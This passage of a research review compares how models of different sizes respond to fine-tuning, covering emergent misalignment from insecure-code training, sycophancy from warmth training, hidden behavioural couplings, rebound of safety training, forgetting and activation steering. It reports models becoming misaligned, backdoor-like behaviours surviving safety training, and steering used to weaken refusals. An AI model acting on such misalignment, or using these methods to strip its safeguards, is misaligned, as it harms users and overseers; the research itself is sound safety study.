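If a model learns the task before the behaviour spreads beyond it, a developer can stop training in between. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training. In the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, they looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. These copies had learned 93 per cent of the task on average. Five had learned at least 90 per cent, while one from a Llama-3.1-70B run had learned 87 per cent and one from a Qwen3-235B run had learned 75 per cent.

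OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give users these intermediate copies, so the pair instead fine-tuned GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank by 76.5 per cent, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7 per cent of its task performance.

Early stopping failed with the medical data because no model could keep 90 per cent of what it had learned without becoming misaligned. On average, misalignment became detectable less than halfway through the fall in training loss. Even with code, finding when to stop requires training a second model on harmless responses for comparison, and a difference between the two that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

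The misbehaviour can also stay hidden until a prompt brings it out. When Schreiber and Goldstein told the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 to act as an evil assistant, it gave misaligned answers 45 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for its secure twin and 74 per cent for the fully trained version. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did so 43 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 21 to 27 per cent for its twin and 52 to 53 per cent for the fully trained version. Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

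Smaller models may look narrower in a run of fixed length partly because they take more steps to become unsafe. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40, so it had little left to learn for most of its training. The last safe copies came at steps 12 and 24 in the two runs of Qwen3-235B, at step 28 in Llama-3.1-70B and at step 32 in Qwen3-30B-Base. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base doesn't fit the pattern, since it was safe until step 36 despite its 671 billion parameters. Training the small models for longer and comparing all sizes at equal task performance would test this explanation directly.

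A larger model might also have a clearer general concept of a careless or malicious speaker, so that one small shift affects more of its answers. Nadaf's experiments used a single model size, so they can't test this. A larger model should also be better able to learn the extra condition that keeps a behaviour confined to code, which would have the opposite effect.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's data, the alignment gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions of a model grew with model size. The data count against another explanation for this, that large models start out better aligned and so have more alignment to lose, because starting alignment hardly predicted the gap (correlation −0.15). Models that started out better aligned did degrade more after training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 between starting alignment and the change in alignment.

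### Harmless traits spread too

Training a model for an ordinary trait can have the same kind of side effects as training it on bad advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the responses in 3,667 exchanges to sound warmer while conveying the same content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten exchanges, ranging from an 8B Llama model to GPT-4o.

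All five models became less accurate after they were fine-tuned to be warm. The chance of a wrong answer on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. To check that fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause, the team trained the 32B and 70B models on the same conversations with cold, direct responses. The error rates of these cold versions ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower. Instructing the models to be warm, without fine-tuning, also caused errors, though less consistently, so the link between warmth and agreeableness was probably present before fine-tuning.

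*Nature* published a version of the study in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Every model was affected, so choosing the 8B one would not have avoided the problem. The study offers little more evidence about size because its models come from four developers. It also describes its largest model, a version of GPT-4o, as having trillions of parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein put the same version at 200 billion.

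Fine-tuning on a narrow trait can cause misalignment even when the two have no obvious connection. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Afterwards, 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on Betley's insecure code produced a rate of 6 per cent on the 48 questions, although the two studies scored answers differently.

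Side effects can also depend on the text a model was trained on before fine-tuning. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 9B and a 20B model on 1,000 documents about invented characters, mixed with ordinary web text. One character loved both owls and acacia trees. Another explained science in the style of a rubber duck and discouraged people from having human friends. After this training, the models showed none of these behaviours.

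The team then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one behaviour from each pair. The other behaviour appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of responses to relevant questions. For example, a model trained only to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Without the earlier documents, the same fine-tuning had no such effect. In the 9B model, training on a similar but unrelated behaviour, such as a preference for cats instead of owls, brought out the other behaviour at most 10 per cent of the time.

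These links can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a new character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Fine-tuning the 9B model on the rubber-duck style then made it recommend whisky in 64 per cent of relevant responses, although no document had mentioned the style and whisky together. A developer could inspect every fine-tuning example and find nothing wrong, so checking that a behaviour has stayed narrow means testing the finished model, of any size, on subjects well outside the training set.

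## How long the behaviour lasts and what the model forgets

A model that passes every test right after fine-tuning can still be a poor choice. Developers often train a model again later, to add a second task or update its knowledge, and the first behaviour may fade. Fine-tuning may also have weakened abilities that nobody retested.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, meaning they tend to return towards their pre-training behaviour when trained further. Their theory treats a model as a program for compressing text. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and one with probability one in a thousand takes about ten. The compression rate for a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length. A model that predicts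 a dataset well also compresses it well, so the compression rate can stand in for the training loss.

Suppose a model has learned from a very large dataset D₁ (the pre-training text) and a much smaller one, D₂ (the fine-tuning examples), and someone then adds a third that is smaller still. The theorem says that the model gets worse at compressing both of the earlier datasets, but at very different speeds. Up to a constant factor,

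rate of decline on D₂ = k × rate of decline on D₁, with k = |D₁|/|D₂|.

With 36 trillion tokens of pre-training and 1,000 fine-tuning examples of 500 tokens each, the ratio of pre-training to fine-tuning data, k, is 72 million. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. They call a model elastic if a simple procedure can return it close to its state before fine-tuning, using far less data than the fine-tuning did.

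The theorem assumes that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, with a few very common responses and a long tail of rare ones. The paper lists this assumption as its main theoretical limitation. The theorem also describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. In practice, recent training has a disproportionate effect. Otherwise, 1,000 examples would barely change a model already trained on 36 trillion tokens. The factor k includes only the sizes of the datasets, not the number of parameters, so the claim that larger models are more elastic depends on experiments.

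### Training a behaviour in and then against it

In the main experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They gave each model the first few tokens of a review and measured how often it continued in a positive tone. A second version used safe and then unsafe answers to users' questions. In Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2B, a small number of opposing examples rapidly weakened the first behaviour, and further examples weakened it more slowly. Models trained on more positive examples showed the behaviour more strongly at first but lost it faster.

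The team then repeated the test on Qwen models with 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters. The larger the model, the faster its score fell at first and the more slowly it fell afterwards. The team plotted these results as curves but left a quantitative analysis of the size effect to future work.

A larger model's score may fall faster because the model learns negativity faster, rather than because it is returning to its pre-training. The negative reviews are training data too, and Bowen and colleagues found that larger models usually pick up a behaviour more strongly from a fixed number of examples. Both explanations would produce much the same curves.

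Another experiment in the paper does give numbers for two sizes in one family. Ji and colleagues saved three copies of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning and collected responses from each. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' responses, and earlier copies on later copies' responses. Training later copies on earlier responses produced the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. If larger models had a stronger tendency to return to their earlier behaviour, the gap between the two losses should be wider for Llama-2 13B than for Llama-2 7B. The gap averages 0.022 for the 13B model and 0.024 for the 7B one, and is wider for the 13B model in only four of nine comparisons. The evidence for elasticity is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it grows with model size is weak.

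In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that some behaviours they had deliberately implanted survived safety training best in the largest models they tested. This looks like the opposite of Ji and colleagues' result, but Ji and colleagues trained directly against the behaviour, on the same kind of prompt. Ordinary safety training may never trigger a behaviour that appears only after a particular cue, so nothing in the loss opposes it. The studies can also differ in purpose. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) points out that studies of such hidden behaviours examine ones meant to persist, and that researchers sometimes design the training examples to make them last.

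One possible explanation for both results is that larger models change more selectively, losing what new examples contradict and keeping the rest. Testing this conjecture would require running both kinds of later training on the same set of models.

### What makes a behaviour last

Later work has reproduced the rebound without testing the effect of size. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found it in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which come from three families. Models that had been trained to be safe became unsafe again quickly, and models with emergent misalignment recovered after a few steps on harmless data.

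Their theory connects the strength of the rebound to how varied the model's responses are. In its simplest form, the pull at each token is

rebound = −s · Σaᵢ² + (1 − s) · Σbⱼ²,

where s is the probability that the response will show the trained behaviour. The a's are the probabilities of each possible next token in responses that show it, and the b's are the same for responses that don't. Once the behaviour is well established, s is close to 1 and the first term dominates. If the model always begins with the same word, Σaᵢ² is 1. If it chooses equally among ten opening words, the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and the pull away from the behaviour is a tenth as strong.

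Huang and colleagues tested this on the Llama and Gemma models with four safety datasets, ranging from a single fixed template to responses in many styles. Models trained on narrower data lost their safe behaviour faster during later training, even when they started out equally safe. This also happened when the later training used general instructions unrelated to safety, so the loss didn't come only from learning the opposite behaviour. A developer with 200 examples who wants the behaviour to last should probably vary the examples' wording, whatever the size of the model.

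The number of repetitions may also affect how long a behaviour lasts. Kopiczko and colleagues improved reasoning by repeating a small set of examples many times, but they tested the models straight after training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) finds that repeating the same solutions makes the trained skill fragile under later fine-tuning. It also cites evidence that models forget facts faster after seeing them in identical text than after seeing paraphrases.

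A behaviour that has disappeared from a model's responses may still be partly there. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, lost mathematical ability came back after training on the answer format alone. Huang and colleagues trained a behaviour into a model, reversed it until the score was back near its original level, and then trained it in again. The longer the first round of training, the faster the model relearned the behaviour. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that in small models trained on artificial grammars, fine-tuning suppresses behaviour quickly but changes the underlying representations slowly. A behaviour's absence from test responses therefore doesn't show that it has been fully removed, and restoring it may take much less training than it did the first time.

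### A scaling law for forgetting

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much general ability models of different sizes lose during fine-tuning. They pre-trained five models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on text from twelve sources, such as scientific papers, emails and computer code. The datasets ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. The smallest is about the size of 300 examples of 1,000 tokens each, though the models learned to continue documents, not to respond to prompts. In some runs, the researchers mixed a small share of the original pre-training text into the fine-tuning data.

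The loss on pre-training text after fine-tuning followed

L = L₀ + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E,

where L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of pre-training text in the mix. The other letters are constants for each source. For scientific papers, α is 0.74, β is 0.30, A is 1,523, B is 544 and E is 0.06. The table applies those values and gives the predicted rise in loss, in nats.

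| Model | 300,000 tokens | The same, with 1% pre-training text | 30 million tokens | The same, with 1% pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41M | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 334M | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 1.27B | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Larger models forget less, and the difference is greatest when there is a lot of fine-tuning data. Across the twelve sources, α ranges from 0.32 to 0.81, so making a model ten times larger divides the size-dependent part of the rise by between 2 and 6.5. The total rise cannot fall below the constant E. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate, which was higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pre-training and so undid some of the final gains. For the largest model and smallest dataset, E accounts for most of the predicted rise.

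Because p and N appear in the same bracket, the formula can also be used to calculate how much larger a model would have to be to match the effect of mixing in old data. With B = 544, mixing in 1 per cent of pre-training text reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger. This multiple ranges from about 4 for legal texts to 92 for mathematics problems. Mixing in pre-training text had little effect on how well the models learned the new material.

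The law expresses forgetting as the absolute rise in loss. Bethune and colleagues also expressed it as a share of the progress made in pre-training, and small models did worse on that measure too, losing up to 80 per cent of that progress. The absolute rise alone could mislead because small models start with a higher loss, so the same rise is a smaller percentage of it.

The choice of learning rates probably favours the larger models. The team set each model's fine-tuning learning rate to one-thirtieth of its peak rate in pre-training, which made it 3.3 times higher for the three smallest models than for the two largest. This was reasonable, because wider models usually need lower rates. But higher rates also tend to cause more forgetting, so the exponents may partly reflect learning rate rather than size.

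### Studies that find larger models forget more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known result in the other direction in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained BLOOMZ models with 1.1B to 7.1B parameters on five writing tasks in turn, using 100,000 examples and the same learning rate at every size. They measured forgetting as the percentage fall in a model's score, averaged over the five stages. On a broad test of knowledge, forgetting rose steadily with size, from 9.5 per cent for the 1.1B model to 18.4 per cent for the 7.1B model.

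The larger models seem to have lost more on the knowledge test because they started with higher scores. The test offers four answers to each question, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Every model finished close to that level, with the smallest falling from 27.2 to 23.8 per cent and the largest from 33.1 to 25.6. Luo and colleagues also suggest that stronger initial performance may explain the trend.

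Reading comprehension is more informative because the models kept some of their ability. Its questions also have four options, so the last column of the table subtracts the 25 points expected from guessing from each score and shows how much of the remainder the model lost.

| Model | Before | After all five tasks | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 36.8 | 27.3 | 9.5 | 81% |
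| 1.7B | 42.7 | 30.1 | 12.6 | 71% |
| 3B | 48.3 | 31.4 | 16.9 | 73% |
| 7.1B | 48.8 | 33.1 | 15.7 | 66% |

The larger models lost more points but a smaller share of their starting score, and the largest still had the best score at the end. Whether larger models forgot more therefore depends on whether the loss is absolute or relative, while the direction of Bethune's result was the same on both measures.

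Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for guessing more carefully. They compare answers question by question and count those that change from right to wrong. Some of these changes are luck. If a model scores a before training and a′ afterwards on questions with k options, the share that luck alone would turn from right to wrong is

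(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′).

A model that scored 60 per cent on a four-option test both before and after training would appear to forget 5.3 per cent of the questions through guessing alone, even if its knowledge hadn't changed. Harmon and colleagues subtracted this effect and found that larger models forgot somewhat less, even though they know more and so have more to forget. This held both when developers specialised models in code or mathematics and when they turned base models into assistants. Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training, forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was low when developers used small datasets to teach reasoning to models that were already assistants, which is the case closest to fine-tuning on few examples.

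The same trend is stronger in translation. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 7B forgot much less than the 0.5B model across all language pairs. More fine-tuning data increased forgetting at every model size, with far more after about 54 million sentences than after about 100,000.

Other results are mixed. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting across most capabilities, although small models lost more of their ability to cite sources. It grouped models from different families into small, medium and large, so differences between families could have hidden a modest trend. *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2025) suggests that larger models learn new tasks better but are somewhat less stable, though its models also come from several families. On balance, larger models seem to forget less, with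 exceptions for particular abilities.

### Running out of room

The simplest explanation is that a small model has no space left. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. As a small model trains on more text, it approaches that limit, and learning something new means overwriting something old. When the researchers trained a 6-million-parameter model on different amounts of text, longer pre-training led to more forgetting during fine-tuning. Among models with the same pre-training loss, larger ones forgot less.

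Capacity is unlikely to be the main problem with few examples, though. Suppose a dataset has 200 examples of 500 tokens, and the model memorises every token at 17 bits, enough to pick one token out of about 130,000. That is 1.7 million bits, less than 0.1% of what a 1B model can store. If fine-tuning on so little data damages a model badly, the more likely cause is that the updates disturbed weights that other abilities depended on.

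Marek and colleagues also found a way to prevent most of this damage without the original pre-training data, which developers often don't have. They had the model generate text before fine-tuning, then penalised any change in its predictions on that text while it learned the new task. This almost eliminated forgetting when they taught a 1B Llama assistant to write code in a hardware design language. Most of their other experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and in those the penalty mattered more than model size. LoRA was no substitute for the penalty when they trained a 205M model on mathematics, since the model learned less and forgot more than it did with full fine-tuning.

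### More pre-training can make a model fragile

Small models may also be fragile because of how long they were pre-trained. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pre-training. The model kept improving on standard tests up to the final version, at 3 trillion tokens. But after each version was fine-tuned to follow instructions, the final one did worse than the one saved at 2.3 trillion tokens, by up to 3 per cent on instruction following and about 2 per cent on standard tests. It did only as well as a version with half as much pre-training. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

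Their explanation is that the same change to the weights does more damage in a model that has trained for longer. They confirmed this by adding random noise to the weights of models with 15 to 90 million parameters. At first, extra pre-training improved a model by more than it increased the damage from noise, so the noisy version improved too. Later the added damage outweighed the improvement, and the noisy version got worse. Fine-tuning produced the same pattern, and the decline began sooner at higher learning rates. Even with the best learning rate for each 30M model, long pre-training eventually worsened predictions of general text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets, and performance on the new task itself on two. This sensitivity differs from ossification, which makes weights hard to change.

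Springer and colleagues also proved that this can happen in a much simpler system, a linear network with two layers. The network learns the features of its pre-training task one at a time, strongest first. Take a feature of strength σ, in a network of width d, and add noise with standard deviation γ to every weight. In the idealised case, learning that feature changes the noisy network's loss by

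(2dγ² − σ) · σ.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the first term is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. So once there is noise, the weak features that the network learns last raise the loss.

For fine-tuning, the proof needs stronger conditions. The new task must use the same features as the old one, it must require much greater strength in those the network learned late, and nothing can hold the weights near their starting values. Suppose pre-training gives a late feature a strength of 1 and fine-tuning pushes it to 3. The feature's error on the original task is then (3 − 1)² = 4. If pre-training had stopped before the network learned the feature, its strength would have stayed at zero during fine-tuning, and the error would be 1. If fine-tuning pushed the learned feature only to 1.5, the error would be 0.25, so the longer pre-training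 would still have been better. By analogy, longer pre-training may do no harm when a narrow behaviour requires little change, though language models aren't linear networks.

There is some dispute about the cause. The OLMo-1B versions came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later version had a lower learning rate as well as more data. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling rate is what makes models fragile, because it lets the weights settle where the loss surface is sharper. Near a minimum, changing the weights by a distance δ in the steepest direction raises the loss by about ½λδ², where λ is the sharpness, so doubling the sharpness doubles the increase in loss from the same change.

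*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports this account. In models with 60 million parameters, an optimiser that avoids sharp regions delayed overtraining, and a shorter period of falling learning rates also reduced forgetting. But Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero for every model in their small-scale experiments and still saw overtraining, so a difference in the final learning rate can't be the whole explanation. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) gives separate evidence that longer pre-training can make language models less stable under fine-tuning.

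Both accounts lead to similar practical advice, which is to fine-tune at a lower learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1B models at several learning rates and found that, when the models had learned the new data equally well, lower rates preserved more of their general abilities. However, Marek and colleagues found that a rate ten times lower needs about ten times as many steps.

### Tokens per parameter

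Overtraining makes it much harder to isolate the effect of model size. An older rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently was to pre-train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Developers now go far beyond this, especially with small models, because a small model trained for longer is still cheap to run. The table uses published token counts and assumes that every Qwen3 model was trained on the full 36 trillion tokens.

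| Model | Pre-training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 3 trillion | 3,000 |
| OLMo-2-7B, as tested | 3 trillion | 430 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 trillion | 520 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 60,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 trillion | 1,100 |

Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in the 7B model at up to 3 trillion tokens, but this may be because it had seen too few tokens for its size. Overtraining in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. If the same ratio applied at 7B, overtraining wouldn't appear until about 17.5 trillion tokens. The ratio could also help explain a finding that Qwen3-0.6B loses more of its general ability than Qwen3-32B, since the two models' ratios differ more than fiftyfold.

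Overtraining can't explain why Ji and colleagues saw a faster rebound in larger models. If their three Qwen models were trained on similar amounts of text, the smallest had by far the most tokens per parameter and should have been the most fragile. They also tested TinyLlama, a small model, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of training, and found a stronger rebound in the later versions. That is consistent with overtraining, but it may also be due to a falling learning rate.

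Bethune and colleagues offer the best evidence that size itself affects forgetting, because they gave every model about 100 tokens per parameter and the larger ones still forgot less. Marek's comparison at equal pre-training loss can't separate the effect of size from that of the amount of pre-training text, since a smaller model needs more text to reach the same loss. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, but this still leaves a model a tenth of the size with ten times as many tokens per parameter. Since an experimenter can't hold both the amount of text and the ratio constant across sizes, separating the effects of size and pre-training takes several lengths of pre-training at each size. Published model families rarely include those, and in most studies that trained their own models for this purpose, the largest had well below a billion parameters.

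## Whether smaller models are easier to steer through their activations

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations while it generates text. Activations are the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next. Steering doesn't change the weights, so it can't cause lasting forgetting, and the model behaves as before once the vector is removed. Several teams have tested whether steering works better on small models, and their results conflict.

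### Making a steering vector

The usual recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA). It starts from pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour, such as a question with a formal answer and the same question with a casual one. The operator runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer and subtracts the casual one from the formal one. The average difference over all pairs is the steering vector d. At run time, each activation h at that layer becomes

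h′ = h + c d,

where c is the strength. A negative c pushes the model towards casual answers.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, instead of the 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Two formal answers have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and their casual counterparts have (2, 1) and (2, 3). The differences are (2, 4) and (4, 4), so their mean, d, is (3, 4), which has length 5. With c = 0.5, adding cd to an activation of (8, 6) gives (9.5, 8).

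Building a steering vector takes one pass through the model per example and no training. Some researchers use fewer than ten sentences, others several hundred pairs. Fine-tuning can make the change in behaviour depend on the prompt, whereas steering adds the same vector whatever the prompt is. The vector is also computed by averaging, without testing whether adding it produces the behaviour.

The operator therefore has to find a good strength by trial and error. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. As the strength rose, the behaviour typically became more pronounced and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant. For a vegan persona, vectors made from more examples worked at higher strengths.

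A model could be easy to steer because a given push has a large effect, or because it tolerates a wide range of strengths. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured this tolerance by choosing the most effective strength that lowered scores on three ability tests by no more than a set number of points, then checking it on new questions. Only 37.5 per cent of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit when it was 1 point, compared with 72.7 per cent when it was 3 points. The usable range varied between models, but size can't be the reason because all four had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

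### A decline across Llama 2

The most direct evidence that size makes steering harder comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models towards or away from refusing harmful requests. The test offered two answers to each request, one refusing and one complying, and the team measured how far steering changed the probability of the refusal. They tried every layer in turn and fitted the peak effect, y, to the number of parameters in billions, x:

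y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x).

| Model | Exponential term | Fitted peak effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.127 | 0.208 |
| 13B | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| 70B | almost 0 | 0.081 |

Nearly all of the decline is between 7B and 13B. The formula has three constants and was fitted to three models, so it can pass exactly through any three points that fall and then level off. The team had no fourth model to test the curve's shape, and a power law with a floor would have fitted just as well. The formula also fails for smaller models. At 1B it gives an effect of 1.66, which is impossible because a probability can't change by more than 1.

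Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. The layer counts don't fit this explanation very well. Steering worked best about 40 per cent of the way through each model, which leaves roughly 19 further layers in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B and 48 in the 70B. The effect more than halved from the 7B model to the 13B, which has five more remaining layers, then hardly changed from the 13B to the 70B, which has twice as many.

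Safety training could also explain the difference between sizes, if it was more thorough at some sizes than at others. At all three sizes, steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it, and Ali and colleagues think this is because safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal. The study covers only refusal.

### A rise across Pythia

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found the opposite trend in the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data. Billa tested 23 two-way concepts, such as Europe versus Asia, and counted how many were steerable at each model size.

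| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable concepts, of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average effect of steering | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

Billa predicted which concepts were "steerable" by applying the model's output layer directly to the activations at each earlier layer and checking whether the most probable token was the right answer. A concept counted as steerable if the token was right for more than 10 per cent of prompts at some layer. The second row gives the measured effect, the average rise in the probability of the target word. It doesn't increase steadily with model size, and the 410M model did as well as the 6.9B one.

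The prediction is also least reliable for the smallest model, where its rank correlation with the measured effect was 0.42, compared with 0.86 for the 6.9B model. In Gemma 2 2B, the output-layer test rarely succeeded on questions the model got wrong. The larger Pythia models may therefore have more "steerable" concepts simply because they answer more questions correctly.

Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, also conclude that "newer, larger models are more steerable". According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the team looked for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas, and learned each from about 100 related and 100 unrelated prompts. But newer, larger models have usually had better training too, so the finding can't be attributed to size alone.

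### The same strength is a different push in each model

Ali and colleagues scaled each vector to the average length of the differences it came from, and Billa added the average difference without rescaling it. Neither set the strength in proportion to the length of the activations. In the two-number example, the operator added a vector of length 2.5 to an activation of length 10, so the vector was 25 per cent as long as the activation. In a model whose activations had length 50, the same vector would be only 5 per cent as long.

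Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined how much this matters. They built vectors for concepts such as Paris and measured how much each one raised the log-probability of the concept's words relative to those of a control, such as Tokyo. Across the Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, the raw vector's length ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the activation's, with no steady pattern by size. When the team used raw vectors, the same settings for every model and a simpler measure (the probability of the concept's first token), the effect rose steadily with size, which made it look like an ability that emerges in larger models.

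They then set the strength relative to the activation:

h′ = h + c‖h‖ · d/‖d‖,

where ‖h‖ and ‖d‖ are the lengths of h and d. Now c = 0.25 always adds a vector a quarter as long as the activation.

The choice of layer can also distort the comparison. The team counted a concept as passing if its own vector favoured its words, the control's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither. When they steered every model two-thirds of the way through its layers, at a strength of 1, the share of concepts that passed varied erratically. They therefore tried a grid of layers and strengths on three-quarters of their 24 concepts, kept the best combination, and scored it on the remaining quarter. They rotated the groups so that every concept was in the test group once.

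| Qwen3 model | Passed, fixed setting | Passed, chosen setting | Average effect, chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

Steering worked best about 80 per cent of the way through every model, so the fixed layer was too early for all of them. The results at that layer could have led someone to conclude wrongly that steering collapses in larger models.

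### What the slope can rule out

With the chosen settings, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to +0.73, so the data are compatible with either no trend or a moderate one. Going from 0.6B to 14B takes about 4.5 doublings, so the interval corresponds to anything from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3 over the whole range, against an average effect of about 12. Wu, Zhao and Chen estimate that ruling out a rise of 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

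Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the team calculated it by resampling concepts, which doesn't account for chance differences between the five models. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives almost the same slope, 0.30, but an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. In a second analysis with fewer test prompts, the team got a slope of 0.31 with an interval from −2.87 to +4.05. Both of these intervals also include a substantial decline.

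The larger models in the same study give some reason to think that steering effects may decline with size. Qwen3-32B had an average effect of only 4.9, and including it would turn the slope negative, at about −0.7 per doubling. Llama 3.1 70B scored 4.5, compared with 11.0 for the 8B model. The team tried fewer combinations of layer and strength on models of 24B and above, which could have lowered their scores, so the team draws no conclusions about the trend at those sizes. But the shorter search included the depth that worked well for the smaller Qwen3 models. Gemma 2 27B scored 22.9 under the same search, slightly above the 9B model's 21.0.

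Scaling the steering vector to the size of the activation may not equalise its effect across models either. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering vectors with the change in activation that occurs when a model's prompt contains correct examples of a task instead of scrambled ones. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as this natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Vectors of the natural length did very little. The two models had different tasks, but the gap suggests that vectors scaled to the same fraction of the activation can have very different effects.

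### Differences between families and behaviours

Models of nearly the same size from different families differ more than Qwen3 models of different sizes do on average. In the tests by Wu, Zhao and Chen, the effect was 7.0 for Ministral 8B, 11.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, 13.2 for Qwen3-8B and 21.0 for Gemma 2 9B.

The behaviour matters at least as much. In Qwen3-8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract ideas. On Llama 3.1 8B, Bas and Novak found that steering slightly outperformed prompting for personality traits, by 90.8 to 87.9 on a 100-point scale, but did much worse at imitating public figures, by 51.4 to 89.1. Imitating Marie Curie requires facts as well as a manner, and a constant change to the activations seems to be poor at bringing up the right facts. Steered answers were also less relevant, averaging 44 out of 100 across all the behaviours, compared with about 80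 for prompted ones.

Some behaviours are easier to steer because the differences from their examples point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares 36 datasets and finds that steering works better, and has the opposite effect on fewer prompts, when the individual differences point the same way as their average. In the two-number example, differences of (3, −6) and (3, 14) would also average (3, 4), but the first points partly in the opposite direction, so steering with the average would push that prompt the wrong way.

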